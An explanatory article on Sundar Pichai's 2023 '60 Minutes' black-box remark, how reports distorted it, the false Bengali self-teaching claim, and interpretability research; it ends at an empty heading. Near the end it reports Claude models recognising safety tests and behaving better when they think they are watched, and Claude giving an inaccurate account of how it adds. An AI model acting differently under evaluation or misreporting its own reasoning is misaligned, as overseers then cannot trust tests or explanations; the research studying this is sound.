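# Sundar Pichai's "black box" remark on 60 Minutes

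## What Pichai said, and how it was reported

On 16 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) call an aspect of it a "black box". He said they do not fully understand it and cannot quite tell why a system gave a certain answer or got something wrong. The interviewer, CBS correspondent Scott Pelley, countered that Google had still turned the technology loose on society. Pichai answered that he did not think people fully understand the human mind either.

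A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not know or understand. Pichai did not coin this usage. *A Review of ChatGPT Applications in Education, Marketing, Software Engineering, and Healthcare* (2023), which appeared the month after the broadcast, applies the term to language models and to deep learning in general, because researchers find it hard to tell how such a model arrived at an output. Research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it is called interpretability. Demichelis (2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, prefers that word to "explainability", mainly because people never have complete and unambiguous access to the information.

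Seconds before Pichai's answer, Pelley told viewers that a Google program had learned Bengali without any training in it, a claim that researchers soon showed to be false. Many reports merged the two statements, and some attributed both to Pichai.

### The setting

The systems under discussion were large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that its developers train on vast amounts of text (the training data) to predict the next piece of text. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, illustrated this to Pelley with "peanut butter and", which Pelley completed with "jelly". The text a user types for the model to respond to is the prompt. A chatbot is a product that a company builds on such a model. *Language Models* (2023), a tutorial for newcomers, distinguishes the model from the products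 built on it and from the behaviour people attribute to those products. The broadcast blurred this distinction by discussing both the chatbot Bard and, without naming it, PaLM, a language model Google had presented in 2022.

Google was under pressure. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'* (Prakash, 2023) put the chatbot's audience at over 100 million active users a month. In February 2023 Microsoft linked its Bing search engine to a chatbot, which threatened Google's 90 per cent share of the world's internet searches. Google responded with its own chatbot, Bard. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) opened access on 21 March to people in the United States and Britain, and described Bard as an "early experiment". According to a Fortune (2023) report on the launch, Google was cautious because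 billions of people reach the internet through its search engine, so a chatbot that spread false information could harm it more than it would harm a rival. Bard had already made a factual mistake in a public demonstration, which according to Prakash wiped $100 billion off Google's market value.

CBS Mornings previewed the interview two days before the broadcast in *"60 Minutes" tours Google's AI lab* (2023), which promoted Pelley's access to the Google campus in Mountain View, California, and to its AI laboratory in London. Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws*, called Google "press-shy" and read the interview as an attempt to take the high road by stressing what the technology does badly. Some of Pichai's other statements fit that reading. He had warned when Google launched Bard that "things will go wrong". Earlier in the *60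 Minutes* segment, after Bard had recommended five economics books that do not exist, he conceded that nobody in the field had solved hallucination, the industry's term for a chatbot confidently making things up. The black-box answer was one of several such concessions, so there is little reason to treat it as a slip.

### The exchange in broadcast order

Two transcripts record the wording. CBS News published its own, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, which editors revised to match the video, according to a note at the end. *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, made independently by Rev, gives the time of each line. The two differ only in minor details for this passage, which begins twelve minutes into the segment and lasts about 75 seconds.

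Pichai explains that Google is releasing Bard slowly, partly to collect user feedback and to build better safety layers before it deploys more capable models. In voice-over, Pelley then calls "emergent properties" the most mysterious of the issues he discussed at Google. He says that some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that nobody expected them to have, and that how this happens is not well understood. His example is a Google program that, he says, adapted on its own after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". According to BuzzFeed News, the accompanying pictures show a user asking questions in Bengali and a program responding in Bengali and English. CBS does not identify the program, but BuzzFeed News identified it as PaLM.

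"Emergent" has two meanings in this field, and people often confuse them. It can mean a skill that a model shows although nobody set out to train it, which is how a speaker in a Scientific American discussion of language models used the word. It can also mean a skill that appears only in larger models. Pelley's explanation is close to the first meaning, but his example goes further because he says the model had no training in the language at all.

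Manyika then tells Pelley that, with very little prompting in Bengali, the model "can now translate all of Bengali", and that Google has therefore begun a research effort to reach a thousand languages. He does not explain what he means by "all", or how much prompting was needed. Researchers distinguish zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples, from few-shot prompts, which contain a handful, and Manyika's phrase could cover either. In what CBS aired, the claim that the model had never been trained on Bengali appears only in Pelley's narration, not in Manyika's remarks.

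Then, at 12 minutes 44 seconds, Pichai appears. His answer lasts 18 seconds and makes four separate points:

- People in the field do not fully understand an aspect of the technology, which they call a black box.
- They cannot quite tell why a system said what it said, or why it got something wrong.
- They have "some ideas".
- Their ability to understand it "gets better over time".

Pichai closes by describing this as the state of the art. He speaks of "an aspect of this", so he is not calling the whole technology opaque, and the words "fully" and "quite" leave room for partial knowledge. His point about particular answers is also narrower than his point about workings in general, since an engineer might know a good deal about how a model processes text and still be unable to explain one odd sentence in its output. How accurate he was is a question for interpretability research, but he made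 a moderate claim, that people in the field partly understand these systems and are coming to understand them better.

Pelley objects that Google does not fully understand how the system works, "and yet, you've turned it loose on society?" His "it" does not refer to quite the same program as before, since the Bengali clip showed a demonstration of PaLM, whereas the product Google had just released to the public was Bard. Pichai does not dispute the premise. His reply in the CBS transcript even begins with "Yeah", though this may be only a way of starting a sentence. The word is missing from Rev's version and from the press reports that quote him. He then makes the comparison with the human mind that critics were quick to dispute.

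The on-screen conversation continues for another minute, and this part bears on what reporters later attributed to Pichai. Pelley asks whether the black box also produced a moving short story that Bard had written for him, and how a program could do that if it only works out the next word. Pichai says some people regard these systems as mere algorithms that repeat what they have seen online, while others think the algorithms are showing emergent properties and can create, reason and plan. He sides with neither view and recommends humility. This is the only time he uses the phrase "emergent properties" in the broadcast.

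### The missing question

Viewers heard Pichai's black-box answer but not the question he was answering. In the broadcast, his "this" comes straight after Manyika's sentence about Bengali, so it seems to refer to the model's surprising skill at translation. Only the order of the clips supports that reading. Pelley asks no question between the two men's words, and the transcript does not show that they were speaking in the same conversation. Pichai may have been talking about emergent skills, Bard, or language models in general. He went on to mention why a system "said this" and why it "got wrong", which would fit a question about a chatbot's answers and errors at least as well as one about Bengali.

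The sequence of the later lines is more certain. Pelley's challenge repeats Pichai's phrase about not fully understanding, and Pichai's reply about the human mind repeats it again, so these three lines very probably followed one another in the interview as they do on air.

CBS certainly recorded more than it showed. Pelley mentions "conversations" with Pichai. In a separate clip, CBS News' *Google CEO shares his concerns about AI*, he asks what keeps Pichai up at night, and in another, CBS News' *60 Minutes asked Google CEO*, he asks whether Google has killed its cash cow. Neither question is in the transcript of the segment, nor is a line Prakash quotes from the interview, in which Pichai calls AI more profound than fire or electricity. Only the unedited recording could establish what "this" meant. CBS News' *The AI revolution*, a written companion to the segment, omits both the Bengali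 claim and the black-box exchange. CBS showed the segment again on 9 July, according to CBS News' *The Revolution; Nicolas Cage* (2023).

### How reports changed the record

Koberg (2023), in *Google CEO admits he, experts 'don't fully understand' how AI works*, an article for Fox News, merged two of Pichai's sentences into one that he never spoke: "You don't fully tell why it said this". Her quotation of the answer therefore lacks the admission in her headline. She also left out Pelley's challenge, a question about why Google had released the technology. Without it, Pichai's response about the human mind reads as a comparison he volunteered.

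TheBlaze's *Google CEO admits he doesn't 'fully understand' how his AI works* cut less of the quote, but the cut had a larger effect. It replaced the words "all of us in the field" with an ellipsis, so "we" seems to mean Google. The headline also turned a statement about the whole field into an admission about Pichai's own product. A reader could reasonably conclude that Google did not understand Bard while its competitors understood their chatbots perfectly well, which is close to the opposite of what Pichai claimed.

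The headlines left out the two reassuring parts of Pichai's answer, that researchers have some ideas and that their understanding is improving. Koberg and TheBlaze included both in their articles, despite errors elsewhere. HotHardware's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Issues Dire Warning Over Rapid Rise Of AI* ended its quotation just before them. Al-Sibai's *Google Surprised When Experimental AI Learns Language It Was Never Trained On* ended its quotation even earlier, before his point about errors. Quartz kept "some ideas" but replaced the statement that understanding is improving with one that more research is needed, which makes it sound as if there had been no progress.

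In *Fortune*, Daniel (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says 'hallucination problems' still plague A.I. tech*, linked Pichai's "black box" answer to hallucinations, or invented facts, and the full headline added that he "doesn't know why" they occur. In the broadcast, that answer and the discussion of hallucinations are more than two minutes apart. The link is plausible because Pichai mentioned a system getting things wrong, and Daniel did include his hedges. But when Pelley asked directly about hallucinations, Pichai called them expected and predicted progress, and did not say that he didn't know their cause.

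Other reports made a more serious error by attributing statements to the wrong speaker. Young's *Google CEO admits he doesn't 'fully understand' how AI chat bot works*, in The Post Millennial, quoted the black-box answer in full but introduced it by crediting Pichai with saying that Bard had developed emergent properties and had learned to translate Bengali without a programmer teaching it. Pichai made neither claim on the programme. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* tried to correct the Bengali story but quoted Pelley's narration as Pichai's own words. Aldridge's *Google's CEO on AI*, a company blog post laid out like a transcript, printed all of that narration under Pichai's name. A few days after the broadcast, Fox News again credited Pichai with the claim about emergent properties in a report on the critics. Al-Sibai and Quartz instead attributed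 the claim about the lack of training to Manyika.

CBS had made the mistake easier. On the day of the broadcast, the programme's Twitter account announced that an AI program "spoke in a foreign language it was never trained to know", without attributing the claim. Readers who saw these versions of the story would have thought that Google's chief executive had said a machine taught itself a language and admitted that he could not explain how. In fact, Pelley made the claim about training, Manyika the one about translating all of Bengali, and Pichai the one about limited understanding. The confusion was avoidable even that week, since AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) and BuzzFeed News distinguished between the speakers.

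TheBlaze, Young and Analytics India Magazine also misidentified the program in the Bengali story as Bard. A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the clip concerned PaLM, whose technology Google later incorporated into Bard. The difference mattered to anyone who wanted to test Pelley's claim, because Google's researchers had published a breakdown of the languages in PaLM's training data.

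## Did the model teach itself Bengali?

The model did not teach itself Bengali. PaLM's training data contained Bengali text, including Bengali sentences next to their English translations. But the story has circulated in three versions, and one of them is partly true. According to CBS's narration, Google had not trained the program to know Bengali at all. Eleven months earlier, Pichai had made a weaker claim, that PaLM's training data included no Bengali sentences paired with English ones. After the broadcast, Google spokesman Jason Post made the weakest claim, that Google had not trained PaLM to translate. A model can be trained on a great deal of Bengali without any translations, and its data can include translations that nobody meant to put there, so each claim has to be checked separately.

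### The demonstration at Google I/O

At the Google I/O developers' conference in May 2022, Pichai (2022) presented PaLM as a way to answer questions for people whose language is poorly represented on the web. In his example, the prompt contained two sample questions in Bengali, each with an answer in both Bengali and English. New questions in Bengali followed. Asked for the national song of Bangladesh, PaLM correctly gave "Amar Sonar Bangla". Pichai said this was not that surprising, because one would expect such content to exist in Bengali. PaLM also correctly answered, in Bengali, a question about popular pizza toppings in New York City, a subject less likely to come up in Bengali sources.

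Pichai was impressed that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". He added that nobody had explicitly taught it to answer questions or to translate. He did not say that Google had kept Bengali out of the training data, and his comment on the national song suggests he assumed the data included it. Pelley's line may be a garbled version of this speech, but CBS did not respond on the record when BuzzFeed News asked about it.

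The demonstration is weak evidence about translation. It consisted of two questions that Google had chosen, and it tested question answering rather than translation. The prompt also included Bengali answers beside English ones, so PaLM had two small pieces of parallel text to work from.

### Bengali in the training data

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, refuted the CBS version with Google's own figures. BuzzFeed News reported that she pointed to Google's paper on PaLM, which put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. Fox News misreported the figure as .006%. The Daily Beast reported roughly 194 million tokens (words and word fragments) of Bengali, which is about 0.025% of the 780 billion in PaLM's training set. Fox's percentage would imply only about 47 million.

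Bengali made up a tiny share of PaLM's training data, but that share was still a large quantity of text. Mitchell explained the demonstration by saying that a model trained on Bengali will, when prompted in Bengali, "slide into what it knows of Bengali". She also said that no AI could speak a well-formed language it had never had access to. M. Alex O. Vasilescu, an MIT researcher quoted by The Daily Beast, said a model without Bengali training might still respond in Bengali if it had been trained on an overlapping language such as Assamese, Oriya or Hindi. PaLM was trained on Bengali itself, so that possibility isn't needed to explain its responses.

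Post conceded the point when he told BuzzFeed News that Google had never claimed PaLM had no training in Bengali. Pelley's words, "not trained to know", can be read more charitably to mean that Google had not set out to teach the program Bengali, but few viewers would have taken them that way after hearing that the program "adapted, on its own".

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to Manyika's statement that the model could translate "all of Bengali". She asked what "all" meant and how anyone had tested it. No test covers a whole language, and Manyika did not cite any test on air. A study released a month later provides the best published evidence on how well PaLM translated Bengali, and it also tested Pichai's claim about parallel sentences.

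### The search for translations

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, had access to PaLM's training data and looked for what they called incidental bilingualism, meaning bilingual text that a model takes in without anyone intending it. They covered English paired with 44 other languages. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They divided the data into "instances", each a whole document or a fragment of one, up to 2,048 tokens long. PaLM's training had joined short documents together, and this step kept unrelated neighbours from looking like bilingual text.
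2. A language-identification program labelled every token. An instance counted as bilingual if it had an unbroken run of at least ten English tokens and another of at least five in the other language. English had the stricter threshold because the program tended to over-predict it.
3. The researchers read 100 of the English-French instances. About 5% were errors and 55% were not translations at all, for example pages that happened to carry unrelated text in both languages. Another 20% contained true translations, and the last 20% had looser links, such as a summary in the other language.
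4. A second program turned each sentence in a bilingual instance into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers in any language. The researchers matched each sentence in the less frequent language with its nearest counterpart and kept the pair if the two were close enough.
5. Filters then removed suspicious pairs, such as those in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other.

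The search found more than 30 million translation pairs across the 44 languages. Briakou and colleagues counted 826,933 instances in Bengali alone and 64,012 that mixed Bengali and English. Of the mixed instances, 16,138 contained at least one translation, and these yielded 43,046 translation pairs. Bengali was a minor language in this data, since French had about 150 times as many pairs, but its presence contradicts Pichai's "never".

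These counts come from software that makes mistakes. The researchers expected its accuracy to vary between languages and to be lower on web text and on languages with little data. They checked a sample by hand only for French. They also trained a separate translation program on the French-English pairs, and it scored almost as well as one trained on the same number of standard pairs, but neither check directly measured accuracy on Bengali. The true Bengali figure could be well below 43,046. It could also be higher, because the method missed translations shorter than a sentence and pairs between Bengali and any language but English.

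Pichai's claim could be true only if all 43,046 pairs were false, which is hard to believe. There is also a small piece of evidence against it. The researchers searched the pairs for labels that introduce a translation, filtered the results by hand, and found "Bengali:" used that way twice.

None of this shows that Pichai knew his statement was wrong, since the study appeared a year after his speech. He may have meant that nobody had deliberately supplied such pairs. But the study also found that the amount of text in a language closely predicts the number of translations that come with it (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). Anyone who knew that PaLM's data included a lot of Bengali web text had reason to expect some translations in it.

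### What a little prompting does

Manyika said that the model could translate Bengali after very little prompting, which makes it sound as though the prompt taught it something. Briakou and colleagues measured the effect of prompts by having the full PaLM model translate 1,012 sentences originally from English Wikipedia. They scored translations out of English with chrF, which gives partial credit for partly correct translations. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation.

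The usual prompt is the label "English:", the sentence to translate, and then "Bengali:", after which the model writes the translation. The researchers compared this with a version with each language's name written in that language, and with the usual prompt preceded by five worked examples.

| English to Bengali | chrF | Output in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Usual labels, no examples | 27.8 | 66.5% |
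| Bengali named in Bengali, no examples | 43.5 | 99.5% |
| Usual labels, five examples | 47.2 | 100% |

With the usual prompt, a third of the output was not in Bengali. Much of the low score therefore reflects a failure to identify the requested language, not an inability to translate. Writing the language's name in Bengali fixed almost all of that and raised the score by 15.7 points without any examples. Five examples raised it by 19.4 points, so changing the label alone achieved about four-fifths of that improvement. Using a two-letter language code instead of the name could also hide the skill almost completely, dropping the score below 1.

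If a skill appears or disappears depending on a label in the prompt, the model had that skill before anyone typed the prompt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes prompting as a process in which the model completes a response without further training or any change to its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Google's staff learned more about what PaLM could do, which is different from the program "adapting" to a new language. Such a discovery can still be a real surprise, and Wei and colleagues thought it likely that researchers do not know the full range of tasks such models can perform from a few examples.

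The same tests partly answer Bender's question. For translation into English, the researchers used BLEU, which also runs from 0 to 100 but counts shared sequences of words. With five examples, PaLM scored 35.4 from Bengali and 47.2 from French on the same set of sentences. It could translate Bengali, though clearly less well than French, and Wikipedia sentences are only a small part of "all of Bengali".

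### Did PaLM need the translations?

Finding translations in the data does not prove that PaLM learned to translate from them. To test the effect of the translations, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models on altered data, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (PaLM has 540 billion). They first replaced the instances containing translations with other bilingual text, then replaced all bilingual text with text in single foreign languages, and finally used only English.

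Text containing translations made up just 0.5% of the training examples, but removing it had a large effect on the smaller model. For the four languages with the most data (French, German, Spanish and Italian), that model's score for translating into English without examples fell from 12.5 BLEU to 5.1. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models seem to learn more from weaker clues. Even after the non-English text was removed, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 17.3 BLEU on those languages. The researchers traced this ability to languages in Latin script, which share letters and many words with English, and to stray foreign text that their filters had missed.

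Bengali has neither advantage, since it uses its own script and had far less text to begin with. These results do not extend to PaLM's Bengali, because the 8-billion-parameter model could hardly translate Bengali under any conditions. Given five examples, it scored 5.8 BLEU translating into English, and 2.8 when trained without the translation data. Translating into Bengali, it scored 4.6 chrF, and 3.6 without that data. When scores are that close to zero, a drop is little evidence about a model that scores 35.4 and 47.2 on the same tasks. The effect of translation data also shrank as the models grew, and two small sizes are not enough to tell whether it would disappear at 540 billion parameters. Only retraining PaLM without its Bengali translations would settle the question, which the study did not attempt.

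A model can learn to translate without parallel text. In the same I/O speech, Pichai announced 24 new languages for Google Translate, a separate product, and said that its model had learned to translate them without seeing any direct translations. PaLM might have learned to translate Bengali in a similar way, but Pichai was wrong to say that it had.

### What is left of "on its own"

In a more careful statement to BuzzFeed News, Post said that Google had trained PaLM on "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it to translate, to answer questions in a Q&A format, or to combine the two. He said it had learned these "emergent capabilities on its own".

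This holds up as an account of Google's intentions. Briakou and colleagues likewise say that PaLM, unlike ordinary translation systems, was not explicitly and intentionally given translation data. The words "on its own" are harder to defend. When a web page gives a sentence in Bengali and then in English, a model learning to predict the next piece of text is in effect being trained to translate. PaLM's data contained thousands of such examples. Their study did not test Post's points about answering questions, although half of PaLM's data was social media conversations, in which questions followed by answers are presumably common.

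Whether this ability is "emergent" depends partly on the definition. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (Melanie, not Margaret) note that some researchers apply the word to any ability a model was not explicitly trained to have, which they consider too loose. They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence requires a new and simpler level of organisation, as when a fluid can be described by its pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules. They think "learning" is an adequate word for most of what the field calls emergent. By that standard, the model in Post's example learned something from its data that its makers had not planned.

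### The dispute over emergent abilities

The dispute is over the word's other meaning, an ability that only larger models have. Wei and colleagues add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their examples is three-digit addition and subtraction, on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Another is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which GPT-3 failed at every size and PaLM passed only at 540 billion parameters.

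Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so a graph of the score shows a sudden jump even though the model has improved evenly. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic with partial credit, they found smooth improvement instead of jumps.

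Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, but argued that it does not explain why models also start to get the intermediate steps of a problem right. Later work has revived the case for real jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a finding by Du and colleagues that abilities appear once a model's prediction error in training falls below a threshold, even when the tests give partial credit. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance plays a part. When models of the same size are trained from different random starting points, some can master a task while others fail it, and greater size gradually improves the odds of success. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that small models improve abruptly during training when they learn which earlier words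 to use for the task.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists translation from a few examples among the emergent abilities and describes their suddenness as contested. The Bengali scores do not show whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily. PaLM scored 47.2 and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.6 on a measure that gives partial credit, but the smaller model also had much less training, and the study tested no sizes in between.

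## How much of a language model is a black box?

The engineers who build a language model can see all of it. They choose its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns a prompt into the next piece of text, and write the procedure that trains it. They also have all of its parameters, or weights, and can record every calculation it makes on the way to an answer. But they can't tell from any of this what the calculations are for. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, and nobody assigns any of them a task. Demichelis imagines neuron number 456 producing the value 0.42, a number nobody can interpret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a March 2025 summary of its research, that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

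Developers know a model's design and weights completely, but they only partly understand what the weights compute. Until recently, they could hardly ever explain why a model gave a particular answer. Tracing an ability to the training data, as Briakou and colleagues did for Bengali, shows where the ability probably came from but not how the model carries it out.

"Black box" is thus a loose term for a developer's own model, which the developer can inspect but understands poorly. Outsiders may not be able to inspect it at all. Anyone can download and examine a model whose developer has released the weights, but a person who uses a company's chatbot through a website sees only prompts and answers. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether findings from open models hold for company models with secret architectures.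 Some researchers use the term more strictly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026) applies "black-box" to methods that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning, and "white-box" to methods that inspect its internal activity. In that sense Bard was never a black box to Google, which could inspect the model's internal activity. A company can end its secrecy by publishing the weights, but that would not cure the lack of understanding Pichai was talking about.

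### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron in a neural network is a unit that combines the numbers it receives and passes on a new one, its activation. Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Because many neurons don't stand for a single concept, researchers can't read a model just by listing which neurons are active.

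The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which have no meaning until they are combined with others.

Researchers train a second program to break a model's internal activity down into patterns, which they call features. Anthropic found many millions of them in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that became active when users asked about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that feature, Claude brought up the bridge in reply to almost any query. This showed that the feature influenced what the model wrote, rather than merely accompanying the topic.

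### Tracing one answer

Features are only the parts. To find out how they combine into an answer, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They used a method that a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduced:

1. They trained a stand-in for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and together they roughly reproduce what the neurons do.
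2. They labelled features by reading the texts that activate them.
3. For each prompt, they measured the gap between the stand-in and the real model and added it as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They copied the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them.
4. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the next word. They drew the result as a diagram, removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.
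5. Because the diagram describes the stand-in, they tested it on Claude itself, suppressing or boosting groups of features to see whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

Claude correctly completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then the capital. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that push the model to name a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". Claude also used a shortcut that skipped the step of identifying the state.

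The tests supported the diagram. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude produced words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the Texas step had played no part.

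People can therefore tell, to a useful degree, why the system gave this answer. But each diagram explains the choice of a single token, and a chatbot's reply may contain hundreds. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a diagram, and longer to check it.

Asking the chatbot for its reasons is quicker but unreliable. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to give such explanations by imitating those in its training data, separately from learning to add.

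### Languages, stories and invented answers

Several of their other findings relate to topics raised on *60 Minutes*. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the language of the original question. Languages shared features most in the middle layers of the model. Sharing was more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between languages with different scripts.

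Shared features would explain how PaLM could answer a question in Bengali about pizza in New York, the example that impressed Pichai in 2022. A fact that a model learns from English text may also be available in other languages, if it has learned enough of them. This is a conjecture, since the experiments covered neither PaLM nor Bengali. English was still something like the default output language in Claude.

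Pelley had asked how a program that only works out the next word could write a moving story. Claude's rhyming couplets suggest part of an answer. Before Claude began the second line of one poem, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted features for a different final word into 25 randomly chosen poems, Claude ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. A model can evidently produce one word at a time and still prepare for a later one, though the researchers saw such planning in only about half the poems they examined.

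They also explained why Claude invents some answers. A model's initial training to continue text plausibly encourages guessing, and later training teaches it to decline questions it cannot answer. In Claude, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar people or topics suppress them. Claude answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responded with an apology when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude named a sport for Batkin.

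The same mechanism failed when someone asked Claude for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the refusal, although Claude had no correct title to offer. Suppressing the familiarity features eventually made it decline. Bard's five non-existent economics books look like a similar error, but nobody has shown that Bard had the same mechanism. Even for Claude, the explanation is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the tests needed unnaturally strong interventions.

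These examples are the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues' rough impression, from prompts they chose themselves, is that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of them. They report that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In the French version of the "small" example, a crucial step depended on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given, so the diagram could not show it.

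### Has understanding improved?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that such models were inscrutable. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's goal as completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as an outline of a computer program.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since stopped treating a complete explanation of models as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, the team wrote that progress had been disappointing and that such goals "still feel far out of reach". The programs that extract features make substantial errors, which show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes the result harder to interpret. Newer models also write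 long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is more to explain. The team had spent much of 2024 on feature extraction and concluded that it is good for discovering unexpected things but often worse than simpler methods when researchers already know what they are looking for.

Google DeepMind's researchers now prefer to choose a practical problem and measure whether a method solves it. Their leading example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0% of certain safety tests, but only because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Google DeepMind did not rule out that attempts to explain models fully might succeed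 with more time and investment.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that its team, which had long aimed to understand models fully, had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text had become good enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them, though not to rely on them as the main defence. He also said the work was urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of how it reached an answer.

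*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to make such translations. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the technique to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed these cases by other methods. Such checks are necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward a true explanation. Another tool reads out concepts partway through a model's calculation, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results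 from a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning.

The most optimistic work of 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, questions superposition itself. The essay, released in October by the AI startup Goodfire, argues that most neurons make sense after all and that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

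Much of that rise may come from better tools and newer models, but Cammarata acknowledges that some of it depends on what counts as "one job", and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. testingthewaters reports a supporting result from a Goodfire follow-up, in which discarding the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at any moment, tracing an answer should be easier.

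Other specialists were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. His figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A list of what each neuron responds to does not explain how billions of weights combine those responses into an answer, and Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations matter.

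### Could a model ever be fully transparent?

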